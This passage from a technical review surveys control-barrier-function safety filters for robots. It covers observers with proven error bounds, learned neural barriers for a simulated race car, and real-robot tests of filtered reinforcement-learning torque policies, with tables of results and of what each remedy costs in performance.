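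*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats measurement error as an actuator error, because the robot executes k(x̂), based on the estimated state, when it should execute k(x), based on the true state. If the controller is continuous, a small measurement error changes the command only slightly, and a robust version of the CBF condition can compensate for the difference. Stronger robustness settings tolerate more error but can make the commands change sharply in response to tiny changes in the state. The paper's proof does not cover discontinuous controllers, such as CAffNet with its null-space term.

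### Observers with an error bound

These margins require a value for ε. An observer estimates the full state from partial measurements. In *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) learn an observer with an error bound for a system with unknown dynamics. They train a dynamics model, the observer's correction term and a function V(z₁, z₂) that measures how far apart two states are. V must decrease along any two observer trajectories, except for terms that depend on differences in their inputs and measurements.

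This requirement is linear in the correction terms, so Bae and colleagues enforce it with HardNet's formula. The formula's corrections depend on both trajectories, but a real observer has only one. Bae and colleagues therefore train a separate correction term to match the constrained ones, and any mismatch adds to the error bound.

If x is the true state and z the estimate, they prove that

|x − z| ≤ √(V(0)/ε_V) e^(−αt/2) + √(ρ_u/(αε_V)) d_u + √(ρ_y/(αε_V)) d_y + √(Δ/(αε_V)).

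Here V(0) is the initial value of V, α is a decay rate, d_u and d_y are the largest errors in the input and measurement, and Δ combines the worst errors of the learned models. The designer chooses ε_V, ρ_u and ρ_y. The first term decays over time, but the others remain. Because of the square root, making the last term ten times smaller requires making Δ a hundred times smaller.

Bae and colleagues tested the observer on the chaotic Lorenz attractor, a bicycle following a curved path, and two coupled models of nerve cells. For the bicycle, the average estimation error after the first second was 0.014 without noise and 0.059 with noise. The bound on this error is much looser. With the bicycle's settings, it multiplies measurement errors by 5, so a measurement error of 0.05 adds 0.25 to the bound. If ε were 0.25 m in the disc example, the margin would be about 1, the value of h at the centre,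 and the robot would have almost no room to move.

The bound also requires the true and estimated states to stay in the training region. Δ is a worst-case value over that region, which is hard to verify for a neural network. None of the three tests connected the observer to a barrier-based controller, so the combination remains untested.

### Learning the model, the controller and the barrier

In November 2026, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, presented a filter in which the dynamics, the nominal controller and the barrier are all neural networks. An integral CBF treats the input as part of the state and chooses how fast it changes:

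du/dt = φ(x, u) + v.

The term φ moves the input towards the nominal command, and a quadratic program finds the smallest correction v that satisfies the barrier constraints. These constraints are linear in v even when the dynamics are not linear in u, as for a car whose tyres are close to losing grip. Limits on the input and its rate of change are hard constraints, while the barrier constraints have slack variables that keep the program feasible.

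Vamsi and colleagues bound how far one command computed from the learned models can differ from the command that the true ones would give. For a single row p·v ≥ q, the difference is at most

T[B_F ε_k′ + L_π ε_F + ½α_φ ε_k + (p̄/σ²)ε_q + (q̄/σ² + 2p̄²q̄/σ⁴)ε_p].

ε_F, ε_k and ε_k′ are the errors in the dynamics, the nominal controller and its derivative, and ε_p and ε_q are the resulting errors in the row. B_F bounds the state's rate of change, L_π is the nominal controller's Lipschitz constant, and α_φ sets how fast φ follows the nominal command. The length of p lies between σ and p̄, and q̄ bounds the positive part of q.

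The most important quantity is σ, the least influence the input has on the barrier. With one input, the correction is v = q/p when q is positive. If q = 0.05, underestimating p by 0.05 changes v from 0.05 to 0.053 when p = 1, but from 0.5 to 1 when p = 0.1. The bound covers one step of a program with one row and no input limits, and Vamsi and colleagues do not claim that its constants hold for the full filter. The bound also concerns the command, so it does not prove that the system stays in the safe set.

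The barrier network is trained to recognise states from which the car can still avoid a collision. A state was labelled safe only if at least one of 22 simulated emergency manoeuvres kept the car clear. This rule labelled as unsafe 0.3% of the states that position alone would label safe at speeds below 1 m/s, and 4.4% at speeds above 4 m/s. The filter also enforces h ≥ 0.2 instead of h ≥ 0, because at that threshold the network classified none of the unsafe states in a held-out sample as safe.

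The main test was a simulated race car on 200 new obstacle layouts at 4 m/s.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided or left the track | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| Planner with a higher-order barrier for a simpler car model | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| Planner with the learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |
| Learned nominal controller with the learned filter | 155 | 1 | 44 |

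A barrier can fail badly when it uses the wrong model. The filter in the second row ignored tyre slip and actuator lag, and its car was unsafe almost six times as often as the unfiltered one. With the learned filter, the planner had no unsafe runs in 200 but stalled more often. That result is still compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about 1.5%.

In a separate comparison on a simpler system, the filter met the actuator limits in every run. SABLAS, an earlier method that learns these limits through penalties, met them in 53% of runs but reached the goal more often, in 89% of runs compared with 71% for the filter.

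Vamsi and colleagues also reduced the friction to 70% of its original value without retraining. The planner was then unsafe on 7 of 16 layouts without the filter and on 1 with it. At 6 m/s the front tyres lost grip and the effect of steering on the wall barrier changed sign, so the filter steered into the wall. A fixed margin cannot correct an error that reverses the direction of the constraint row.

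### Filtering learned torque policies on real robots

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of a filter on two real robots, the seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm and the 19-joint Unitree H1 humanoid. This filter corrects the policy's commands while the robot moves, whereas CBF-RL removed its filter before running on a humanoid.

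The policy outputs target joint positions, which a conventional controller converts into torques. The filter's quadratic program chooses joint accelerations that stay close to the policy's command and satisfy limits on joint position, speed and torque, and on the distance between parts of the robot's body. For a joint with speed w and speed limit w_max, the barrier is h = w_max − w and the row is

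dw/dt ≤ λ(w_max − w).

Position and collision limits have relative degree two, so they use a higher-order barrier condition. Muraccioli and colleagues tested one objective that keeps the torques close to the policy's and another that keeps the accelerations close. A disturbance observer estimates outside forces and model errors from the robot's motion.

On the arm, the filter changed normal reaching movements by no more than half a millimetre beyond their usual variation. When the researchers changed the policy's reference posture, the unfiltered arm exceeded a joint limit and shut down, while the filtered arm stayed within its limits. The table gives violations per second for the humanoid, with simulation results in brackets.

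| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque objective | Filter, acceleration objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Joint speed | 1.05 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |
| Torque | 8.97 (3.14) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Self-collision | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Total | 10.04 (3.14) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |

Total violations fell by 92% with the torque objective, but almost all of the reduction came from torque limits, which simple clipping can also enforce. Speed limits are a better test of the barrier rows because meeting them depends on how the robot actually accelerates. Speed violations fell by about a quarter with one objective and rose by about a quarter with the other. The runs lasted about a minute, so chance could explain some of these changes.

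Model error is a likely cause. The manufacturer's model of the humanoid was off by more than 8 kg, and Muraccioli and colleagues could correct it only partly. The disturbance observer also lags when a foot hits the ground. Muraccioli and colleagues show that if the acceleration error never exceeds δ, a joint can exceed its speed limit by at most δ/λ, the same bound as for the windy disc.

Satisfying the constraints did not keep the humanoid upright, because none of them concerned balance. In 200 simulated trials with an aggressive speed command, 84% of the unfiltered runs ended at a joint limit and 16% in a self-collision, after a median of 2.6 s. With the filter, no run violated a limit, but every run ended in a fall after a median of about 3 s.

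The program became infeasible only on uneven ground, at a rate of about 5% with the torque objective and 11% with the acceleration objective. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks. One applied torques that slow every joint, and the other returned to the policy's own command with clipped torques. Median survival was 10 to 11 s with either fallback, and the differences were not statistically significant. Neither fallback guarantees that the limits hold while it is active.

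### What each remedy costs

The distances in the table are for the disc example, with a speed limit of 1 m/s and updates every 0.1 s where sampling matters.

| Gap | Remedy | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| The input stays constant between updates | Margin of ½Tη and a gain of at most 1/T | Outward motion stops 5 mm from the edge, or 25 cm with the oldest margin |
| The same gap, handled by predicting the next state | Condition on the predicted h | Possibly very large inputs; no guarantee between updates |
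| The output jumps | Rows that also hold just outside the safe set | No extra margin, but motors cannot follow the jumps exactly |
| The model is wrong | Margin for the largest error | With a margin for a 0.1 m/s wind, the robot stops nearly 10 cm short in calm air |
| The measured state is wrong | Margin proportional to the error | For a 5 cm error, outward motion stops about 11 cm from the edge |
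| The state error has no known bound | Learned observer with a proven bound | A loose bound can leave almost no room to move |
| The barrier ignores what the vehicle can do | Learned barrier based on emergency manoeuvres | 31 stalled runs out of 200 instead of 20 |
| No input satisfies the rows | Slow the joints or return to the clipped policy | No measurable loss of survival time, but no guarantee during the fallback |
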